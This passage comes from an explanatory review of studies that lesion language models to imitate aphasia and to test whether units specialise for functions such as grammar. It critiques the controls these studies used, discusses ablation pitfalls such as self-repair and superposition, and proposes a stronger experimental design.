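The location of the damage also seemed to matter. Semantic errors were most frequent after damage to layers 8 to 20, which fits other evidence that middle layers represent meaning. However, the same amount of noise did less harm in the first five layers than elsewhere. Middle layers might produce the most semantic errors because damage there tends to be of medium severity. Comparing layers only at settings that left the same number of correct answers would test this.

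The researchers' main interest was in relating the model's errors to the brain. They did this in four steps:

1. For each of 24 regions in the left hemisphere, they used the patients' data to fit a linear formula that predicts damage to the region from the proportions of each error type.
2. They entered a damaged model's error proportions into the formulas to obtain a predicted brain lesion.
3. They found the five patients with the most similar errors and averaged their real lesions.
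4. They calculated the correlation between the predicted lesion and this average, then compared it with the correlations for 2,000 random sets of five patients.

Of the 410 patients in the database, 214 had usable data for naming and 184 for sentence completion. The researchers left out versions of the model that made almost no errors, almost never responded or made nearly all their errors of one type. Patients with similar errors gave a better match than the random baseline for 67.1% of the remaining versions on naming (1,333 of 1,987) and 68.3% on sentence completion (1,522 of 2,228). By chance, this would happen for about half of the versions. The average gain in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

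This comparison would probably succeed for almost any error profile in the human range, even one that didn't come from a language model. Given an invented profile with many semantic errors, the formulas would predict the lesion typical of patients who make many semantic errors, and the five closest patients would be such patients. Their lesions should therefore resemble the prediction more than random patients' lesions do. So the result mainly confirms that patients' errors carry some information about their lesions. Running the same four steps on randomly generated profiles would show whether the model's errors add anything.

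The statistical evidence is also weaker than the extremely small p-values suggest, because the test treats thousands of versions of one model as independent, and versions with similar errors will often share the same five patients. In another analysis, 88 of the 410 patients had exactly the same number of responses of each type as some damaged model. Such matches are easy to find with ten test items and 7,200 versions to choose from.

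Fridriksson and colleagues also report that the formulas predicted damage in the ventral stream, a set of brain pathways important for meaning, when a version made mainly semantic errors. When a version made mainly sound errors, the formulas predicted damage in the dorsal stream, which helps to assemble speech sounds. They caution that this division may simply come from the patient data used to fit the formulas. That is very likely, since a formula fitted to people whose semantic errors go with ventral damage will predict ventral damage for anything that makes semantic errors.

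The human evidence, which the team calls "external ground truth" for interpreting language models, is less complete than that phrase suggests. Even in the best-predicted region, the formulas explained only 26% of the variation between patients. Neurologists are also still revising their understanding of what well-known areas do. They long thought Wernicke's area was mainly for understanding speech, but Live Science describes recordings from 28 people with epilepsy in which cells there became active about a quarter of a second before the person spoke.

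According to Europa Press' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*, the journal *Patterns* has published the team's research. Fridriksson told the agency that the correspondence is between patterns of failure, not structures. He and a co-author have a financial interest in the approach through companies that hold patents on it.

### Units chosen for each type of aphasia

Fridriksson's team damaged each layer in turn and observed the effects. Another approach is to choose units whose damage should produce a particular type of aphasia. In *Finding Modularity in Large Language Models*, Wang and Li (2025) disrupted components of a model to imitate patients' behaviour. In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this with smaller components and scored the results with a version of the Western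 Aphasia Battery.

The researchers compared two related models. In OLMo, an ordinary transformer, they lesioned neurons in the MLP blocks. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers has 64 separate MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router chooses eight of them for each token. Removing 2% of the experts means removing about 20 of 1,024.

To choose the units, the researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on 313 text samples from speakers with Broca's aphasia and another on 63 from speakers with Wernicke's. They scored each weight by its size and gradient during this training, much as Cui and colleagues did to find a core shared by three languages, and added up the scores within each unit. For each type of aphasia, they targeted the units with the highest totals.

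A high score means that the unit's weights strongly influenced how well the model predicted patients' speech. It doesn't show that removing the unit would make the model speak like a patient. An expert also receives a gradient only when the router selects it, so experts used often in ordinary processing will tend to score highly for both types.

The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish transcripts of the two types of aphasia, and ran it on the copies that had learned from patients' speech. In OLMoE, it assigned 85% of the Broca copy's output and 90% of the Wernicke copy's output to the intended type. In OLMo, the figures were 80% and 95%. Imitating a patient's speech is different from producing it after a lesion, so running the classifier on the lesioned models would be more informative.

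Wang and colleagues made the lesions by removing between 0.5% and 2% of the units from the original models. They also compared the units' grammatical roles for selections of up to 10%, but didn't run the clinical test on models with those larger lesions. The test has four parts (spontaneous speech, comprehension, repetition and naming), and a formula combines the scores into an Aphasia Quotient from 0 to 100. The intact models scored between 93.97 and 94.82. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, so any of these models would be diagnosed with it after losing little more than one point.

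In both models, the quotient fell as the lesions grew, and it fell further after target lesions than after random lesions of the same size. As in the other size-matched comparisons, the target lesions were more severe, which weakens the comparison. For OLMoE, a better control would be to lesion random experts that the router uses as often as the target experts.

The claim that mixture-of-experts models separate the two types of aphasia more clearly rests partly on these curves. In OLMo, the curves for Broca and Wernicke lesions came together as the lesions grew. In OLMoE, the quotient fell faster after Wernicke lesions, with the widest gap at about 2%. But the quotient is a single total, so a gap between the curves shows that one lesion did more damage than the other, but not whether the damage differed in kind.

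Separate scores for the four parts of the test could provide better evidence. If the Broca lesion lowered the spontaneous speech score more, and the Wernicke lesion lowered the comprehension score more, the result would be a crossover. The published results include only the combined quotient, so they don't show whether this happened.

They support the difference in kind with two other observations. For one, they removed single units and measured the effect on each grammatical phenomenon in the BLiMP benchmark. The experts chosen for the two types of aphasia had clearer and more distinct profiles than the neurons chosen in OLMo, whose profiles were similar and spread over many phenomena. This suggests that the two sets of experts contribute differently to grammar, but it doesn't establish that losing them would produce two different aphasias.

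The other observation is a set of answers to "How are you today?" After the Broca lesion, OLMoE answered only "Yes". After the Wernicke lesion, OLMo answered "You are not an AI model." These answers are what the two types of aphasia would suggest, since the first is short and the second is fluent but off the point. But they come from a single question, and a model that was deteriorating generally could easily give either kind of answer at some stage.

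### Attention lesions and MLP lesions

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) took more care over severity in a larger experiment, reported in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*. They lesioned five models with about a billion parameters each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one matrix of one layer to zero. Three of the matrices belong to the MLP block and correspond to G, U and D in the formula for gated models. The other four belong to the attention mechanism. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions in the text the model draws on, and the value and output matrices determine what information it takes from them.

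They scored 112,426 responses with the test from *The Text Aphasia Battery (TAB)* (2025), which they had created because clinical tests assume a patient with human abilities and motives. The models had to repeat a word, answer questions such as "Do you cut grass with an axe?" or describe a scene. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each response for 21 symptoms, including unclear meaning, missing grammatical words and invented words.

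Attention and MLP lesions were about equally harmful on average. At least one symptom appeared in 56.8% of responses after attention lesions and 59.4% after MLP lesions. To compare the kinds of symptom, the researchers treated the 21 symptom rates as a list of numbers and calculated the distance between two lists:

distance = √( (a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₂₁ − b₂₁)² )

where a and b are the rates of each symptom after the two kinds of lesion. The distance between the average attention and MLP profiles was 3.73 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.45 to 5.66. MLP lesions led to more responses with unclear meaning, stock phrases or a change of topic.

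That distance is small. Increasing the severity by one step, for instance from 50% to 75% of the weights, typically moved the profile almost exactly as far, by 3.68 points. From a single profile, a classifier correctly identified whether the lesion was in attention or the MLP block only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then tested whether unequal damage could explain the difference. They paired each MLP lesion with the attention lesion of the same layer and severity whose responses were closest in length. The distance was still 3.25 points. Pairing the lesions by average number of symptoms gave a distance of 4.60. If all damage of equal severity produced the same mix of symptoms, these distances would have shrunk towards zero. This is reasonable evidence that the two kinds of lesion damage different things, at least in these five models.

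However, it isn't evidence of a crossover. Six symptoms were more common after MLP lesions than after attention lesions, by an average of 1.25 points, while the other 15 differed by only 0.08. Attention lesions thus had no comparable group of symptoms. Pairing lesions by total symptoms can create the appearance of one, because when the totals are equal, a lesion with more of some symptoms must have fewer of others. Matching by perplexity forces the same kind of trade-off.

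In two of the models, Roll and colleagues also matched lesions by KL divergence, which measures how much the lesioned model's predictions differ from the intact model's. The 96 matched pairs had a median distance of 28.3 points. The median was also 28.3 when they matched lesions by the change in the model's final internal state, and 27.2 when they matched on both measures.

These distances look much larger, but each comes from a single pair of lesions, and each profile rests on only 20 prompts, so random variation adds a lot to them. A smaller check on Gemma, with ten symptoms and a different scoring model, gives some idea of how much. Two lesions that removed different random weights from the same matrix were 13.5 points apart on average, while a key-matrix lesion and an MLP lesion were 17.3 points apart. Interpreting the 28.3 points would require knowing the distance between pairs of attention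 lesions that also match on KL divergence.

The experiment also had a size-matched control. In the first 13 layers of Gemma, deleting a whole matrix shortened the responses and reduced the variety of words, but deleting an equal number of randomly placed weights did neither. The random lesions, like the random controls for language units, did too little harm to be useful for comparing error types.

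### Depth and severity

The symptoms also depended on which layers were damaged. Missing grammatical words and endings were most common after lesions to the earliest layers. Several problems with meaning peaked with lesions in the first half of the network, and false starts and distorted words peaked with lesions about 60% of the way through. Lesions in roughly the last 30% of the layers had almost no effect.

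Roll and colleagues speculate that models handle grammar and meaning early and leave the details of expression to later layers. Severity could also explain the results, because early lesions did more harm overall. When the researchers deleted one matrix in Gemma's first layer, the model responded with "the" over and over. Such a response would count as short and simplified, but a model that can hardly produce language at all would be expected to respond the same way. Distorted words might then indicate milder damage rather than damage to a particular stage of processing.

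The peaks also don't show how common each symptom was, because the researchers rescaled every symptom to run from its lowest rate to its highest. Sound-related symptoms appeared in only about 0.2% of responses, so their peak depends on few cases. The natural next step would be to compare early and late lesions at equal KL divergence, which the researchers have already calculated for several layers.

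Fridriksson's team found that early layers were relatively resistant to damage, which seems to contradict this result. But they added noise to weights in a much larger model, whereas Roll's team deleted weights in small ones, and a layer might tolerate noise but not deletion. Model size may also matter. Roll's team found that lesions to a single layer produced no detectable symptoms in a model with 7 billion parameters. When they lesioned several layers at once, removing 25% of the gate matrices' weights caused repetition in 41% of responses, compared with 2% for the key matrices. The two lesions clearly weren't equally severe at that dose.

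### The dispute over clinical syndromes

Researchers disagree about whether the effects of damaging language models resemble aphasia. Roger Newman-Norlund, one of Fridriksson's co-authors, told Europa Press that language models make errors very similar to those of humans. Wang and colleagues conclude that their lesions produce the output typical of each type of aphasia. Roll and colleagues found that the differences from human aphasia far outweigh the similarities.

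Researchers scored 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of speech from people with and without aphasia, for the same symptoms they had looked for in the damaged models. Word-finding failures appeared in 22.2% of the human texts and 0.3% of the models' responses, while repetition appeared in 10.9% of the human texts and 43.4% of the models' responses. In a smaller sample labelled by speech-language specialists, 50 of the 306 human texts fitted the definition of a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model texts did.

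A comparison with intact models complicates this. The table gives the average rate (%) of the symptoms in each category for human narratives and the models' longer responses.

| Category | Human narratives | Lesioned models | Intact models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 18.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Grammar | 17.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Fluency | 15.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Speech sounds | 4.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Repetition, stock phrases and change of topic | 14.2 | 33.4 | 32.3 |

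The intact models had nearly the same profile as the lesioned ones, so the lesioned models' frequent repetition is mostly typical of small models that always choose the most probable next token. On average, the lesions added little repetition. But the averages include many lesions that had almost no effect, such as those in late layers, so they don't describe the effects of a damaging lesion well. The people with aphasia were probably far more impaired than the typical lesioned model.

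This also weakens the finding that no model text fitted a syndrome. A syndrome is a combination of symptoms, so a text with only one or two can't fit one. In the labelled sample, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together in the human texts and only three in the models' texts, but rare symptoms have few chances to occur together. Comparing human and model texts with the same number of symptoms would be fairer. Most of the human texts didn't fit a classical syndrome either, and Roll's team regards the traditional types as loose groupings that hide large differences between patients.

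Both sides could be partly right. Wang's team chose units for their link to a type of aphasia and looked for the expected effect, while Roll's team averaged over every matrix and layer, which could hide a few lesions with a clinical pattern. But a search through thousands of lesions will find some that resemble Broca's aphasia and others that resemble Wernicke's by chance, as Juola and Plunkett found with random damage to a small network. When Roll's team selected for lesions that resembled particular types of aphasia, they did find some.

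A fairer test would use half of the prompts to choose one lesion for each type of aphasia and then adjust the lesions until they raised perplexity equally. On the other half, the Broca lesion should make the model omit grammatical words more often, while the Wernicke lesion should make it produce fluent nonsense more often. If that crossover also held for new random masks and a second scoring model, it would be hard to dismiss the two syndromes as stages of one decline.

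## Problems that no choice of control removes

The studies of language units, Wasserstein neurons, cognitive domains and aphasia used different controls, so they exclude different alternative explanations.

| Study | How the researchers chose units | What they held equal | What they measured | Explanation they excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language units | Stronger response to sentences than to non-words | Number of units | Grammar and other language benchmarks | Losing any 1% of units does this much harm |
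| Wasserstein neurons | Irregular pre-activations on Wikipedia text | Perplexity | Two grammar benchmarks and eight other tests | The two lesions differ only in severity |
| Four domains | Estimated effect on the answers to each task | Number of neurons | Accuracy on 45 other tasks | One test is more fragile or one lesion more severe (for language and formal reasoning) |
| Aphasia: noise in each layer | Every layer in turn | Nothing | Types of error in naming and completing sentences | None, because the errors also changed with severity |
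| Aphasia: units linked to patients' speech | Influence on predicting that speech | Number of units | A combined aphasia score and sample answers | Any lesion of this size lowers the score as much |
| Aphasia: attention and MLP weights | Every weight matrix in turn | Response length, number of symptoms or KL divergence | Rates of 21 symptoms | Equally severe damage always causes the same symptoms |

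More careful matching would strengthen most of these comparisons. But even two perfectly matched lesions could mislead a researcher because of problems with ablation itself or with the choice of units and tests.

### Activity outside the normal range

Ablating a unit can give later layers inputs unlike any they received in training, which is one source of the harm that Li and Janson call spoofing. A drop in performance after zero ablation therefore doesn't prove that the unit was important, as Hanna and colleagues point out.

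Normalisation is one way a small lesion can have wide effects. Before each attention or MLP block, models such as Llama divide the vector z by the root mean square of its d entries and then apply a learned scaling:

z / √((z₁² + z₂² + … + z_d²) / d)

Suppose the vector is (3, 1, 1, 1). Its root mean square is 1.73, so normalisation gives (1.73, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58). If an ablation sets the first entry to zero, the root mean square falls to 0.87 and the result is (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15). The other three normalised entries have doubled, although the ablation changed only the first. Real vectors have thousands of entries, so only an unusually large one would have this effect. Such an entry might explain why removing a random 1% of Gemma-2B's units did so much harm.

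Average values are less extreme than zeros but can also be abnormal. A neuron that is −1 half the time and +1 the other half has an average of 0, a value it never takes. If one neuron is active only when another is silent, setting both to their averages produces a combination that never occurs. Values from an alternative input, which Han and colleagues used, are realistic for each neuron separately, but the combination is still unrealistic because the chosen neurons have their values for "130 − 129" while the rest of the model is processing "132 − 129".

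The lesion of Wasserstein neurons has the same problem. A pre-activation of zero is ordinary for one neuron, but the control lesion in Llama kept about 40% of the neurons in every layer from going negative. Some of its harm to performance on science and common-sense questions might therefore come from abnormal input to later layers rather than lost information. Matching on perplexity equalises the total harm but does not show how much of it came from the abnormal input.

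Researchers could help to separate the two causes by replacing the activation function's outputs for a neuron's negative pre-activations with the average of those outputs, instead of setting the pre-activations to zero. This would preserve the neuron's average output and remove only the differences among negative values, which Kong and colleagues believe the model uses for grammar. If accuracy on TSE still fell close to chance, their explanation would be much stronger.

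The best general approach is to use several replacement values and rely on results that hold for all of them. The separation of language from formal reasoning held for all three replacements, although two of them gave much smaller losses.

### Self-repair

A lesion can also do less harm than expected because other parts of the network compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied this in a model with 7 billion parameters from the Chinchilla family. The model completed factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. The researchers measured the importance of each layer in two ways:

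- The direct effect is the amount that the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred token.
- The total effect is the change in that logit when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because losing a layer should also disrupt the later layers that use its output. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18, for instance, attention layer 20 contributed more than before, and some later MLP layers that normally lower the logit of the preferred token lowered it less.

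| Contribution to the logit | Intact model | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablated attention layer | 4 | 0 |
| Later attention layer | 1 | 2.5 |
| Later MLP layer | −2 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 1.5 |

The ablated layer's direct effect is 4, but the logit falls by only 1.5. McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. It surprised them because they had trained the model without dropout, which disables random units during training and so might encourage a network to develop backups.

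*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation for single attention heads. In Pythia 1B, many heads in the later layers showed imperfect self-repair over a million tokens of text.

Self-repair, in which later layers compensate for a lesion, could produce a double dissociation between two sets of neurons that each contribute to both grammar and reasoning. If later layers can make up for the first set's contribution to reasoning but not to grammar, lesioning that set harms only grammar. If they can make up for the second set's contribution to grammar but not to reasoning, lesioning that set harms only reasoning. Matching on perplexity wouldn't reveal that both sets contribute to both tasks, because researchers measure perplexity after the repair.

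The control lesion in Llama spared grammar, which shows that the model can handle grammar without the low-ranked neurons' negative pre-activations. Those neurons may still contribute to grammar when the model is intact. Attribution patching can also miss such contributions. Its derivative includes the response of later layers, so if those layers can compensate for a neuron's loss, the neuron may receive a low score however much it normally contributes.

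The evidence for self-repair comes from attention layers and heads, and small sets of MLP neurons may behave differently. Researchers could check by measuring each later layer's direct effect before and after a lesion. If a layer's effect grows, they could ablate that layer together with the original target. A joint loss much larger than the sum of the losses from ablating each alone would indicate that the later layer had been compensating for the target.

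### Features spread over many neurons

Counting neurons makes sense only if neurons are the parts that do separate jobs. Many respond to several unrelated features of the input. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across them. A network with two neurons could represent three features like this:

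| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 |
| Q | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| R | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Setting neuron 1 to zero erases P, but Q and R still differ in neuron 2. Setting neuron 2 to zero makes Q and R identical and leaves P intact. Tests of whether the network can detect P and whether it can tell Q from R would show a perfect double dissociation, even though neuron 1 responds to Q and R as well as P.

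Rotating all three patterns by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71), (−0.97, 0.26) and (0.26, −0.97). The distances between them stay the same, so the network represents the features equally well. But removing either neuron now leaves the three patterns with different values, and the double dissociation disappears. Whether lesions reveal a double dissociation can therefore depend on how the features happen to line up with the neurons.

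Lesioning a large set of neurons reduces this problem but does not remove it. Kong and colleagues lesioned only the negative range of neurons, and the positive range of the same neurons apparently has other functions. A whole neuron may therefore be too large a unit for some purposes and too small for others.

Researchers could treat each expert in a mixture-of-experts model as a unit. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes experts in OLMoE with quite narrow roles. One promotes the word pieces that complete rare chemical terms, another handles legal citations, and a third supplies the rules of role-playing games. These descriptions are based on the contexts and tokens associated with each expert, so they don't establish what the model would lose without that expert. Each expert also contains many neurons, which could have different roles.

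Researchers could also remove a direction instead of a neuron. If h is the model's internal vector and d is a direction of length 1, the lesion is

h′ = h − (h · d)d

An experiment could ablate a direction found by a probe for grammaticality and use random directions as controls. This handles features that are spread over many neurons, but overlapping features remain a problem. If features P, Q and R overlap, removing the direction for P also removes the part of Q and R that lies along it. Since no unit of ablation is clearly right, the safest conclusions are those that hold whether the experiment ablates neurons, directions or larger components.

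### Selecting and testing on similar items

If a researcher selects units with a test and then uses the same test to measure the effect of lesioning them, the result partly reflects the selection. Some of this circularity comes from chance. If none of the 131,072 units in Llama 3.1 8B really distinguished sentences from non-words, the top 1% would still have t values above about 2.3, but those units' t values would average zero on new items. Testing on new items avoids this problem. Chance had only a small role in selecting the agreement units that Kryvosheieva and colleagues found, since both halves of the data gave mostly the same units.

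New items don't help if they share the irrelevant features of the old ones. Sentences from one template have the same length, the same kinds of words and the same position for the critical word. Units that respond to any of these features could pass a test on new sentences from the same template.

Han and colleagues tested each lesion only on other tasks. This is a stronger safeguard, but it protects less when the tasks share a format, as seven of the nine physical tasks do. Claude Opus 4.5 also generated the templates for all seven, and the researchers then checked them.

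The other two physical tasks have a different format. One asks which of two objects to put at the top of a backpack, and the other asks questions such as whether a bottle or a brick is easier to stack. The researchers have already run every combination, so they could report separately how much the lesions based on the seven similar tasks harmed these two. A large drop in performance would be good evidence that the neurons matter for physical reasoning and not just for the shared format.

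### Necessity, sufficiency and mechanism

A lesion shows that a model needs certain units under the test conditions. It doesn't show that those units are sufficient for the task, or that the researchers have found all the units involved. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits partly for this reason, since their faithfulness score tests whether a circuit is sufficient.

The top 1% of Wasserstein neurons would almost certainly fail a test of sufficiency, since a model also needs attention to connect a subject with its verb. They could still be an important part of the grammar mechanism. A circuit can also be sufficient without being necessary. If a model has two separate circuits that can each do the task, lesioning one of them may do nothing.

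Showing that units are both necessary and sufficient for a task does not show how the model does it. A neuron that is necessary for agreement might detect that the subject is plural, amplify a signal from an earlier layer, or supply a constant that later layers depend on. Removing it could lower the TSE score by the same amount in all three cases.

Counterfactual ablation can separate some of these possibilities. If the chosen neurons carry grammatical number, giving them the negative pre-activations they have on "The authors" should make the model prefer "laugh" after "The author". If they only supply a constant, the swap should change very little. This test is more informative than a lesion because the hypothesis predicts a particular error.

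To help locate the damage, researchers could lesion Wasserstein neurons throughout Llama, then restore their negative pre-activations in four layers at a time. If restoring the first four layers raised TSE from 55% most of the way back to 84%, the later lesions would matter little by themselves. If restoring any single group of layers failed to do this, the damage would have built up across the network.

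### Lesions in a microprocessor

It's easier to judge a method on a system whose workings are already known. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the processor of an old Atari video game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 of its transistors were connected. The resulting simulation was accurate enough to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

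Jonas and Kording removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some were necessary for only one game, so a neuroscientist might have called them Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors.

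The researchers call this finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors form simple circuits, such as ones that add two numbers, which a program can use for any purpose. One game presumably depended on an operation that the other two didn't need, and a fourth game might depend on it as well.

A Donkey Kong transistor fits the relative definition of specialisation as long as the tests are these three games, which is a serious problem for the definition. Pairing it with a Space Invaders transistor gives a double dissociation. The scores are correct, but the label "Donkey Kong" describes the test, not the transistor's function. Similarly, neurons that a model needs for TSE might compare similar tokens for many purposes, including agreement.

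The comparison has limits. Engineers designed the processor to run any program, and the games are stored outside it, whereas a language model's weights contain both its general machinery and what it has learned about particular tasks. Specialisation for a task is therefore more plausible in a language model. The processor is also far more fragile. Removing one transistor stopped every game in 44% of cases, while removing a random 1% of neurons barely affects most language models.

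Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the processor could repeat one simple operation instead of running a whole game. For language models, this means using narrow tests that differ in one operation. Using many tests, as Han and colleagues did, also helps, because ablating a unit with a general function is then more likely to affect several of them.

### A model with built-in specialisation

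Researchers can also test their methods on a model whose parts have separate jobs by design. AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, built such models, called MiCRo, from five small language models. They made four copies of every layer and intended them for language, logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. A router sends each token to one of the four copies, again called experts. Training had three stages:

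1. They trained the experts on 3,055 examples in which another model, GPT-4o, had assigned each sentence to one of the four domains.
2. They froze the experts and trained only the router on the same examples.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without assigning tokens to experts.

The division largely remained after the third stage. Removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics benchmarks, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. Removing the language expert lowered scores on every benchmark.

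These models have a logic expert by design, so the result for the language expert supports the earlier point that a language lesion can lower mathematics scores even in a model with separate units for reasoning.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then tried to locate the experts using the three localizers from the earlier study of language units. They took the 10% of units that responded most strongly and checked which experts contained them. As expected, the localizer for demanding tasks mostly picked out the logic expert. The language localizer favoured the language expert in early layers but the world-knowledge expert in later ones. The localizer for social inference was the least successful, although it did better in the larger of two Llama models.

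Separate evidence suggests that the social expert does handle social content, since the router's tendency to choose it correlated at 0.7 with people's ratings of how much a sentence concerned someone's mental state. The localizer therefore probably missed units that were there, perhaps because ten pairs of stories are too few. So its mixed results in ordinary models are weak evidence that those models have no units specialised for social inference.

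The language localizer's result is harder to interpret. The localizer could have picked the wrong expert in later layers, or the world-knowledge expert could have taken over some language processing during the third stage, since training can change the role an expert was designed for.

MiCRo could also help estimate how often a system with separate routes produces double dissociations, a rate that Davies lacked for his calculation with Bayes' theorem. AlKhamissi and colleagues trained a comparison model with four experts per layer but no assigned domains. Researchers could choose units in both models by the same method, lesion them, compare the effects with those of perplexity-matched controls, and count the double dissociations. The estimate would be rough, because the comparison model may have developed some specialisation of its own.

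### A stronger experiment

A better test of whether a set of neurons is specialised for grammar could combine these remedies with the improvements to matching described earlier.

1. Choose the target neurons with one set of materials, and fix the choice before running any tests. Keep whole grammatical phenomena and sentence formats for the test, not just new sentences from the same templates.
2. Draw 199 random control sets from the remaining neurons, taking an equal share from every layer. Enlarge each set until its lesion raises perplexity as much as the target lesion does.
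3. Repeat this at several severities, from a slight rise in perplexity to a doubling. Check the match on fiction and conversation as well as encyclopedia articles, and use at least two replacement values.
4. Give the comparison task the same format, chance level and intact accuracy as the grammar task. Knowledge of geography, for example, could use pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Spain", with the same scoring as TSE. Report the margins in log-probability as well as accuracy.
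5. Test the interaction against the random sets. Suppose the target lesion costs 20 points on grammar and 5 on geography, while the controls cost 8 and 10 on average. The interaction is (20 − 8) − (5 − 10) = 17. Then treat each control set as if it were the target and compare it with the average of the others. If none of the 199 gives an interaction as large as 17, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.
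6. Measure the direct effects of later layers before and after the lesions. If a layer compensates for the target or a control, ablate it too and test both tasks again.
7. Exchange the target neurons' activity between singular and plural sentences, then restore it in the lesioned model a few layers at a time. If the exchange changes the verb as predicted and the restoration repairs agreement, trace which later components use the signal.
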